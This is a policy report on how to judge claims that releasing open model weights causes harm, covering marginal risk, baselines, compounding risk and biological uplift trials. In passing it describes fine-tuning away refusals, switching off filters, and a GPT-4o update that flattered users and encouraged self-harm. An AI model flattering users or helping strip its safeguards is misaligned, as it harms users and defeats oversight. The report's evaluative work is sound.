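# Standards of evidence for claimed harms of releasing open model weights

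## What releasing model weights means and why it cannot be undone

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that are learned in training and determine the model's output. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model, change it and pass it on. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Amazon have all released models this way. With closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps the weights and customers can use the model only through an app or a programming interface. Companies, researchers and governments disagree about whether open releases help people carry out cyberattacks, make biological weapons or produce abusive images, and whether the law should restrict such releases. Some companies on each side have a financial stake in the outcome.

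### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model's abilities are stored almost entirely in numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring its output a little closer to the target. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, says its Kimi K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which surveys the research with advisers from more than thirty countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives away the product of that spending, because others can copy them for almost nothing.

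Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A law firm can fine-tune a model to draft contracts. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse certain requests, such as requests for malware, and other people can use it to remove those refusals.

Those trained refusals are safeguards built into the weights. Other safeguards, such as input and output filters, account monitoring, and bans for customers who break the rules, work only as long as the developer runs the model. A developer can include filters with a download, but the user can simply switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Trained refusals are somewhat harder to remove, but according to the same paper, enough fine-tuning undoes the safeguards of any model, and people have already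 produced thousands of open text models with the refusals removed. Tamper-resistant training can at most make removing them laborious.

Closed models can also be misused. Attackers still often get past their safeguards by wording requests cleverly, and researchers have removed refusals using the fine-tuning services that some closed developers sell. However, a closed developer can still notice misuse and respond to it.

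### Open weights and open source

People often call these models "open source", but the label is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with everything needed to study and rebuild it, under terms that let anyone use it for any purpose. For an AI model, that would mean the weights, the code, and the training data or at least a full account of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had little incentive to report this. Fully open models such as OLMo and Pythia exist, but most come from research groups.

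In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, sorts their licences into permissive ones, which allow almost anything, and custom ones, which attach conditions. For example, large businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and companies above a $10 billion threshold must undergo a security review before using GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese firm Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai). Courts have tested few of these terms.

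Releasing a model's weights without its training data and code carries almost all the risk of misuse but only part of the scientific benefit. Someone can misuse the model with the weights alone, but a scientist needs the data to trace the model's biases to their origin.

### Five properties of an open release

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) identifies five ways in which open models differ from closed ones: broader access, easier customisation, local use, no means of recall, and weak monitoring. Some of its 25 authors worked for companies with a stake in openness, including Meta and Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing models. The list is hardly in dispute, though. Casper and colleagues, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Safety, describe much the same features when they explain why open models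 are hard to manage. The two papers share four authors.

With broader access to model weights, universities, small firms and communities in poorer countries can build on a model they could never have paid to train, and more companies can compete to sell applications. People whom a closed provider would turn away can use the model too. Meta tried to widen access while keeping such people out by limiting who could obtain its LLaMA model in 2023, but users shared copies through peer-to-peer file sharing.

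People who are allowed to use a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 is far too big for a home computer. According to Mozilla, the best model that runs on one server scored ten points below the top score on a general index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 below. This limit seems to delay access more than prevent it. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best performance from a year earlier or less.

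Most of the practical value of open models comes from customisation. Developers have adapted them to minority languages and to medical note-taking. Kapoor and colleagues also see a political benefit, because a handful of companies no longer decide alone what a model may say. But anyone who runs the model, including a fraudster, can now make that decision. People have fine-tuned open models for malicious tasks and shared the modified models.

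Local use means that a hospital or bank can process confidential records without sending them to anyone. An offender enjoys the same privacy.

Open models are hard to monitor partly because users can run them locally. Whether a user runs a model on a personal computer, on rented general-purpose servers or through a specialised hosting company, the developer does not see the user's requests by default. Specialised hosts know which models they serve, so some co-operation with them is possible. The lack of monitoring helps some research. Kapoor and colleagues mention a study that simulated how people behave online, including toxic speech, and needed a model without filters. But it also means the developer cannot spot a user planning a crime and close the account.

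Releasing weights also makes misuse harder to measure. A closed developer can search its logs for abuse and publish what it finds, but no such logs exist for an open model running on private machines. A low count of known incidents is therefore only weak evidence that few occurred, though it is no evidence that many did.

### No recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. Four months later the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and people have since downloaded them from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues compare the two cases and point out that OpenAI could not have undone the gpt-oss release if that model had turned out to have a comparable fault.

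After releasing weights, a developer can ask hubs to delete the files. According to Bengio and colleagues, this is a significant obstacle for casual users. Motivated users will find a copy that someone saved or uploaded elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and products already built on the faulty version keep the fault.

Permanent access to a model helps scientists repeat their own experiments, because a downloaded model stays as it was, whereas closed developers regularly retire old models. Although the access is permanent, the danger may change. It may shrink as defenders fix the weaknesses that the model could exploit, or grow as people find better ways to fine-tune it, and nobody knows at the time of release which will happen.

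Developers therefore have to take precautions before publication, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering withstood hostile fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues are more guarded. They note that filtering has markedly reduced what models know about dangerous biology in some experiments, but that one attempt on gpt-oss did not work. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking ability at all, since attackers and defenders need much the same skills, so Moonshot used the method where its effect is about the least certain.

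As a further precaution, developers can release a model in stages. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own interface on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Twelve days is not long, but a developer who sees something alarming in that period can still withhold the weights.

### From LLaMA to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The stakes of an irreversible release depend on how capable the model is, and open models have improved quickly. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). That August, OpenAI published its first open weights since 2019. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, though behind the best American models.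 Until Kimi K3 followed in July, American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between each open release and the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. The table gives his figures for five of the main releases. Most of the dates are Lambert's.

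| Weights published | Model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta (US) | |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Zhipu AI (China) | |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 95 |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI (China) | |
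| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 64 |
| December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

The lag grows again after each open model is released, until the next one arrives. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap between open and closed models is roughly three months on public benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average of four months for January to May 2026, using a lenient test in which an open model counts as having caught up unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. The estimate rose to six months when Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher. Epoch also gave two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Leading closed developers do not always release their best models, and open models tend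 to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones.

The second reason has a fair amount of support. *How far behind are open models* compared models on 17 benchmarks and estimated that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, using an evaluation that included two tests developers could not have trained on. Most recently, Amazon (2026) ran a public coding benchmark on which the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and the closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On unpublished tasks from Amazon's businesses, Kimi scored 58.6 and Opus 85.3. Amazon designed this second test, and its own Ergo ranked first among the open models, so that ranking deserves some scepticism. Amazon has a less obvious motive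 to favour Anthropic's model.

Three months is therefore better read as a lower bound than as a best guess. The lag also varies by skill, and in cybersecurity it is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Whatever the exact lag, the best open model seldom introduces a wholly new ability. It usually offers one that customers of closed models already had, but the developer can no longer control who uses it and for what.

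### Who says so, and what to ask of them

In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues argued in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's release had significantly increased what malicious hackers can do. They work for Anthropic, which sells a closed model that competes with GLM-5.3. They may still be right, and may be unusually well placed to know. Firms that publish or promote open models have the opposite incentive. Policymakers cannot settle the matter by choosing whom to trust, so they need to decide what evidence to require when someone who may profit from being believed says that a release causes harm.

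A claim of harm must be precise enough for evidence to contradict it. It also needs a baseline, because what matters is the marginal risk, which is the harm expected with the release minus the harm expected without it. The type of evidence depends on the harm. For biological weapons, it comes largely from trials of whether AI helps people do the work. For cyberattacks, it comes from capability tests like those on GLM-5.3, and for malicious files and abusive image models, it comes from what investigators have found on model hubs. In older disputes, established firms warned that opening up a technology would endanger security. Those disputes give some idea of how such warnings tend to turn out, and so of how to weigh evidence from a company that gains from the outcome. Before drawing a conclusion, policymakers must also decide how much proof a restriction needs and check whether it would reduce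 the harm at all.

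## Stating the claimed harm and choosing what to compare it with

The claim "open models are dangerous" is hard to test because almost nothing that happens could show it to be false. If no disaster follows a release, one may still come later, and a disaster that does follow may have had another cause. To be testable, the claim has to state who will cause what harm, with what resources, by what steps and by when.

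### A claim that can fail

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks cyber risk down into scenarios, each with its own attacker (graded by capability), target and method. In one scenario, fairly capable attackers break into a small company through software exposed to the internet, then demand payment to unlock its data and keep it private. In another, weaker attackers buy stolen passwords and threaten to publish what they find. A model that excels at finding flaws in software would help far more with the break-in than with buying a password, though both scenarios might be called "AI-enabled cyberattacks".

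Suppose a minister warns that a new open model will lead to more ransomware attacks. A testable version of this claim might be that, within twelve months of the release, criminal groups without their own exploit developers will run the model on rented servers to break into small firms, and that these firms will lose at least $100 million more than they would have without the release. The figures are invented, but investigators could check each part of such a claim. They might find that the groups cannot afford the servers, that the model fails at a step the groups cannot do themselves, or that the groups still buy passwords because it is easier.

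Claims about open models need to specify who would cause the harm more carefully than claims about closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, who depend on ready-made tools, from skilled developers who can fine-tune a model on one machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of an AI developer. These groups help each other, for example when a professional team removes a model's refusals and uploads the result for ordinary users to download. A claim about unskilled criminals may therefore be sound even if one step takes great skill, as long as the claimant explains who will do that step for them.

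The deadline matters because released weights stay available permanently, so without one a claimant can always say the harm is still to come. Setting a deadline commits the claimant to a time by which some sign of the harm should be visible, though the danger may continue after that.

A claim should give the amount of harm as an absolute figure. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a statement that attacks of some kind have tripled may describe a rise from two to six.

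### Marginal risk

Small firms were losing money to ransomware before anyone published a language model, so the total cannot be the measure of what a release does. Marginal risk leaves out what would have happened anyway:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm under a named baseline

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. If small firms' expected ransomware losses next year are $2 billion without the release and $2.1 billion with it, the marginal risk, meaning the expected harm the release adds, is $100 million. Neither a critic who cites only the $2.1 billion nor a defender who replies only that ransomware already exists has stated that increase.

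The same subtraction applies to rare catastrophes. If a release raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, it adds 100 expected deaths a year. This estimate depends almost entirely on two tiny probabilities that nobody can observe directly, so it deserves much less confidence than an estimate for ransomware. Marginal risk can also be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

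*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method in which analysts first quantify every step of a scenario as it would go without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement. They then estimate the same steps with language models available. Comparing the two sets of estimates shows which step the AI is supposed to make easier, which a single overall estimate would hide. The method works best where there is a long record of incidents, as with phishing, and relies most on opinion where incidents are few.

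### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a checklist. They adapted threat modelling, a method in computer security for working out who might attack a system and how, into six steps:

1. **Threat.** Name the misuse, the people who would carry it out, their resources and their method. A lone hacker works differently from a state agency.
2. **Existing risk.** Describe how much of this harm occurs without open models.
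3. **Existing defences.** Describe what already limits the harm, including technical measures such as spam filters and laws such as those against distributing child abuse material.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show what open models add. If a model only reproduces what Wikipedia has on a pathogen, it adds nothing. A phishing email written by AI still has to get past the filters that catch those written by people.
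5. **Ease of new defences.** Estimate how readily defenders could meet the added risk, including with open models of their own.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion takes for granted, such as how fast models will improve or how quickly attackers will adopt them.

The checklist covers everything in the ransomware claim above except a deadline, which policymakers should add. The fifth step matters more than it may seem, because a release can add a lot of risk on its first day but little a year later if a cheap defence exists and people adopt it.

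### How seven studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues then picked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and scored each study on the six steps. The table shows the scores.

| Misuse studied | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | New defences | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | None |
| Cyberattacks | Partial | None | Partial | None | Partial | None |
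| Disinformation | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | Full |
| Biological weapons | Full | None | Partial | None | None | None |
| Voice-cloning scams | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Sexual images made without consent | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Child sexual abuse images | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete, and four offered no evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it does not show on its own that open models increase the harm. Some of the studies were not designed to show this. The voice-cloning study dates from 2019, and none of the studies had to compare open models with anything to be chosen.

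The disinformation study's finding may be right and still leave the question of harm open. The study showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. However, Kapoor and colleagues think that writing is probably a small part of the cost of an influence campaign, compared with running fake accounts and keeping them from being blocked. If so, the saving may barely change how much propaganda people see.

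Only the study of child abuse images completed every step. Its researchers found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined, which gave them a baseline. They traced most of the generated images to Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and explained why watermarks and other defences fell short. They could also count the harm directly, which is not possible for pandemics caused by chatbots, so part of the gap between this study and the one on biological weapons (by Gopal and colleagues) reflects the subject rather than the care taken.

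The marks are judgements, and some of the people who gave them worked for companies that promote open models, but they published a reason for every mark. A reader who suspects bias can check those reasons.

### Two cases with opposite answers

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two kinds of misuse themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated vulnerability detection (using software to find security flaws in other software) and considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent.

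Attackers had automated tools for finding flaws long before language models. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program masses of odd input until something breaks. Defenders use the same tools, so they can find and fix flaws first, and many companies pay outsiders who report them. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models to find flaws. It was also unclear whether keeping a model closed would stop them, since a request to find flaws in code looks much the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker. When Kapoor and colleagues gave ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 the same faulty code, both spotted the flaw. Language models were also already helping defenders, for example by enabling a popular fuzzer to test more code.

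This verdict dates from February 2024, and later models give reason to doubt it. It depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on improving models not dramatically shifting the balance between attackers and defenders. Fasano and colleagues' claim about GLM-5.3 implies that such a shift has begun. The lack of known criminal use was also weaker evidence than it may seem, because no central record exists of how open models are used. The verdict also never covered cyberattacks in general, and Kapoor and colleagues noted that creating malware is a separate threat that needs its own analysis.

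Fake sexual images also predate open models. People made them with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram produced more than 100,000 using an earlier face-swapping technique. But open models changed what an ordinary person could do. Someone can fine-tune a model on photographs of a particular woman, and once that version is available, others can use it without any skill. The developer of a closed image model can block such requests, but users of an open one can easily bypass the block. By early 2024 there were several documented incidents with real victims.

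Defence is harder here too. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues saw no practical way to stop the general-purpose ones from spreading. They thought it feasible to crack down on versions made specifically for this abuse and on the platforms that circulate the images, although encrypted and anonymous channels limit how effective this can be.

The conclusions differ mostly because of the second, third and fifth steps. In vulnerability detection, the old tools were already powerful, and the new ones are as useful to defenders as to attackers. But a woman whose classmates have made fake images of her gains nothing from having the same model. The weights are open in both cases, so openness alone doesn't support either conclusion.

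### One release, three baselines

Marginal risk can only be measured against a stated baseline, and different baselines can give very different results for the same model. For example, before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports the results.

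The release might add a great deal compared with existing tools such as search engines and textbooks. The best open and closed models on the test scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, and a search engine does not answer follow-up questions the way an expert does.

gpt-oss-120b was slightly less capable than OpenAI's leading closed model, scoring 1.2 points lower. On this comparison, the release adds the freedom to use such abilities without refusals, monitoring or the risk of a ban. How much this helps a criminal depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they work well.

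Compared with open models that people could already download, the release added very little. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored about the same.

All three answers can be correct at once. A critic who has search engines in mind and a defender who has Kimi K2 in mind can argue for hours about biology without disagreeing on a single fact about it. (None of these scores is itself a measure of harm, because answering test questions is some way from making a weapon.)

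Developers do not agree on a baseline either, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes their choices as inconsistent. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies had safety policies that referred to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta's policy treated a model as critically risky only if a given catastrophe would not happen "without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if either of two models could enable the same catastrophe, neither would count as critically risky.

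Probably the most common defence of an open release is that something just as capable is already available, and it is often a good defence. Williams and colleagues list three conditions it depends on. They were writing about companies that weaken their safeguards after a rival does, but the conditions apply equally well to open releases.

- People who want to cause harm must know about the existing model. If they have never heard of it, a release by a famous company may be what alerts them.
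- They must be able to switch to it easily. A new model with the same scores that runs on a home computer would serve people whom an older, larger one shut out.
- Using the two models together must give them no extra help. Models with different strengths may achieve more in combination than either does alone.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Their doubts seem a good reason not to treat the added risk as exactly zero, but they do not show that it is large. In many cases, easy switching alone will keep it small.

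A simple way to check a developer's choice of baseline is to apply it to the developer's own products. A closed developer that measures a rival's open release against a world with only search engines should be willing to report its own latest model against the same baseline. An open developer that compares its release with last month's open models should be asked how those models would have compared with the open models available before them.

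### Small increases that add up

The most serious objection to judging releases by their marginal risk is that the increases from successive releases can compound into a large rise in total risk, even if each one looks tolerable. Bengio and colleagues make this objection in their 2026 report.

Suppose that a certain kind of harm stands at 100 and that each new open release raises it by 8% of its current level. The first release raises it to 108, the second to 116.6, and the fifth to 146.9, a total increase of 47%. All five would still pass a rule that no release may add more than 10% to the level just before it. Five releases can come within months, as GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo did between June and December 2026.

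*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open release against the previous one a "slippery slope". Williams and colleagues describe a similar process among closed developers, and add that the least careful company can end up setting the standard for everyone. An open release could start this process. If closed companies loosen their safeguards because a comparable open model exists, the release has caused harm that no test of the open model would detect.

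The 8% is an assumption, however, and real increases might not compound like this. New models often replace old ones, so if a criminal group already has a model that does everything it needs, the next release may add nothing. Defences also improve. If defenders cut the harm by 5% after each release, five releases raise it by about 14% instead of 47%, and a cut of about 7.4% each time would cancel the rise. The previous year's safety report, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said more generally that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. The objection therefore proves that someone who only ever looks at one release at a time would not notice a rise in total risk, but it does not prove that total risk is rising.

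A forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, goes further and rejects the concept altogether as an excuse for building dangerous systems. It compares AI companies to virus laboratories and imagines one with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. The existence of other careless laboratories would not excuse it, but neither would marginal risk, properly calculated. If one laboratory already creates a 1% monthly chance, a second one like it raises the chance to almost 2%, so its marginal risk is nearly the full 1%. The excuse works only when a new system duplicates an existing danger instead of adding to it, as when an attacker needs only one capable model and already has it. The post fairly criticizes companies that confuse these two situations, but it is a weak argument against subtracting the existing risk.

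### A fixed reference date

The obvious solution is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and recommends that developers state which they use. Policymakers could go further and require developers to measure every release against a baseline from the same date. In the example above, a rule that harm may not rise more than 25% above its level on that date would allow the first two releases but block the third, which would bring harm to 126.0.

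The rule needs a limit on accumulated risk as well as a date. The 2025 safety report says companies or regulators must decide how much risk is tolerable before they start comparing, since otherwise there is no limit to check the accumulated total against.

Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by an association of leading AI companies, notes that a fixed date could hold back developers who respect it while others continue with weaker safeguards. The companies have an interest in saying so, but the problem is real, especially for open weights, which cross borders in minutes.

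A second problem with measuring from a fixed date is that it holds the latest developer responsible for increases caused by earlier releases. The third release in the example takes the total to 26% above the starting level, but most of that came from the first two, which nobody can withdraw. Blocking the third would prevent a rise of 9.3 points and leave 16.6 in place. The date is also somewhat unfair, because it excludes the contribution of anyone who published before it. Established companies would therefore have good reason to lobby for a date just after their own releases.

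Finally, the baseline becomes harder to estimate every year. In 2026, comparing a release with 2023 technology requires estimating how criminals, police and software companies would have behaved for three years without the models released since.

The fixed date is worth keeping despite these drawbacks, but they are a reason to report two numbers: the change since that date and the change from the present situation. Policymakers can use the first to judge whether the total harm has grown too large, and the second to estimate how much harm they could prevent by stopping this particular release. If the first is large and the second is small, that would suggest spending on defences, since the models responsible are already out. Policymakers should choose the date before they know whose release it will affect.

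### Benefits, unknown risks and the 2026 framework

Even a perfect estimate of marginal risk would not settle whether to allow a release. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework offers no way to weigh the risk against the benefits, or to count what society loses when a developer holds a model back. If a model slightly increased fraud but greatly helped medical research, the six steps would measure only the fraud. They also cover only kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of. And although they can show that, for example, developers of image models and social media platforms should act together, they provide no way to enforce this.

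Open models are hard to track, as Casper and colleagues note, so the evidence needed for the fourth step may not exist for years.

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 fills some of these gaps. It comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.3, so it is partly a developer's proposal for judging developers like itself. It is still stricter than the 2024 checklist on several points.

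Kapoor and colleagues left open what to test. Tse and colleagues' biggest addition is to have developers assess both the released model and what a well-resourced attacker could get out of its weights after fine-tuning. They would have developers repeat the affected tests after any material change, such as a change to the training data or to the model's ability to use tools. They also set a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones, because a closed model's developer can reduce some of the risk through monitoring.

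They classify a model by weighing four factors: where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model is unacceptable when the first three together outweigh the fourth, so weights that are acceptable in a well-defended society could be unacceptable in a poorly defended one. Models then fall into a green zone (release), a yellow zone (release in stages or to selected users) or a red zone (suspend the release). Z.AI says it released GLM-5.3 in stages, giving vetted security partners access before it published the weights.

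Tse and colleagues accept the compounding objection and ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. But another part of their framework still uses a moving baseline, because it sets the amount of scrutiny by comparing a release with the best closed models. A release that surpasses them gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that matches them gets standard tests, and one well below them gets a lighter check. Every open release for which Raschka gave a figure trailed the best closed model on general ability, so on that measure none would have faced the strictest review. A model that warranted standard tests in January could qualify for the lighter check in December without having become any safer, because closed models had improved.

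## Judging studies of whether AI helps people make biological weapons

Biological attacks are too rare to compare how many occur before and after a model's release. Researchers instead look for uplift, which is how much access to a model improves people's performance. To do this, they give a model to some people and withhold it from others. They also test models without human participants. People on both sides of the argument about open weights have cited such work for conclusions it could not support.

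### How an uplift study works

In the standard design, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. Both groups may search the internet, but only one may use AI. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results without knowing which group they came from. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be similar in skill and motivation, so a difference in scores too large to be luck is probably due to AI.

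Without a comparison group that uses only the internet, a study cannot measure how much a model helps people beyond what they could already do. A correct answer from a model shows that the model can supply it, but a volunteer might have found the same answer with a search engine.

Researchers should name the main outcome before they start, because if they measure twenty unrelated outcomes, at least one will probably appear to change by chance. They usually report the result as a risk ratio with a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed with AI and 5 of 100 succeed without it. The risk ratio is 2, but the interval runs from about 0.7 to 5.6, so AI may have made success anywhere from about 30% less likely to more than five times as likely.

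*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that advanced AI testing has almost no established standards. Even the definition of "uplift" varies. A RAND paper uses the term for any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI institute has used it for help with harmful tasks in the real world. A policymaker who reads that a model "provides uplift" should first check which meaning the writer intends.

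### What the design can hide

Most trials recruit beginners, because the main fear is that AI will give ordinary people an expert's abilities. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more, since they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists would mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recommends that developers specify the kind of attacker before they test. Otherwise, readers may assume that a reassuring result about one kind applies to all of them.

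The choice of task matters at least as much. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outscored experts on three of the four tests with an expert score. That is a large effect on the accuracy of answers, but it does not mean that AI makes a novice four times as likely to produce a weapon. The study was also fairly small. Ten people did all the written tests, switching between the two conditions in a fixed order, and another 47 did the programming tasks. Models working alone often beat the novices using them, so the uplift could grow as people learn to use the models better.

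A trial meant to assess open weights should turn the model's safeguards off, because anyone can fine-tune the refusals away. Leaving them on tests a closed product as customers get it. The difference may be small, though, since 89.6% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

Time limits can distort a result in either direction. A trial that lasts an afternoon misses help that becomes useful only over months of work, but it can also exaggerate the advantage of AI, because speed matters more when time is short.

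The internet-only group may still get help from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, points out that search engines now include AI answers, that participants can use a chatbot at home, and that people who know each other may share what they have learned. All of this makes the measured uplift smaller than the real uplift.

### The studies of 2023 and early 2024

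Three early studies still come up in debates, although the models they used are long obsolete.

*Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models...* (Gopal et al., 2023) describes an exercise in which 17 people tried to find out how to obtain a pandemic virus, using Meta's open model Llama 2 and a version fine-tuned to stop refusing. The original model mostly refused, but the fine-tuned version gave some participants nearly all the key information. Gopal and colleagues argued that releasing the weights of more capable models would enable more people to acquire biological weapons, however well developers safeguarded the models. The exercise showed that refusals offer little protection once someone can fine-tune the model. But it had no internet-only group, so it could not show that participants learned anything they couldn't have found by searching.

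In January 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research institute, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Small teams spent up to seven weeks planning a fictional attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Expert graders found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Defenders of open models took this as a sign that AI adds little to what a search engine provides. The study was fair evidence that the models of 2023 did not transform attack planning. But it had so few teams that it would probably have missed a moderate effect, and it did not test laboratory work.

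Later that month, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI reported a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' written answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the result as at most a mild uplift. Critics and defenders could both quote the results accurately, because the data were about as consistent with a modest improvement in finding information as with no improvement.

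### A trial with 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with dual-use laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

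Participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they learned which group they were in. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know whose they were.

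The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table shows the effect of AI on this outcome and on each task.

| Outcome | Difference in success rate, percentage points (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
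| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring out liquids | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
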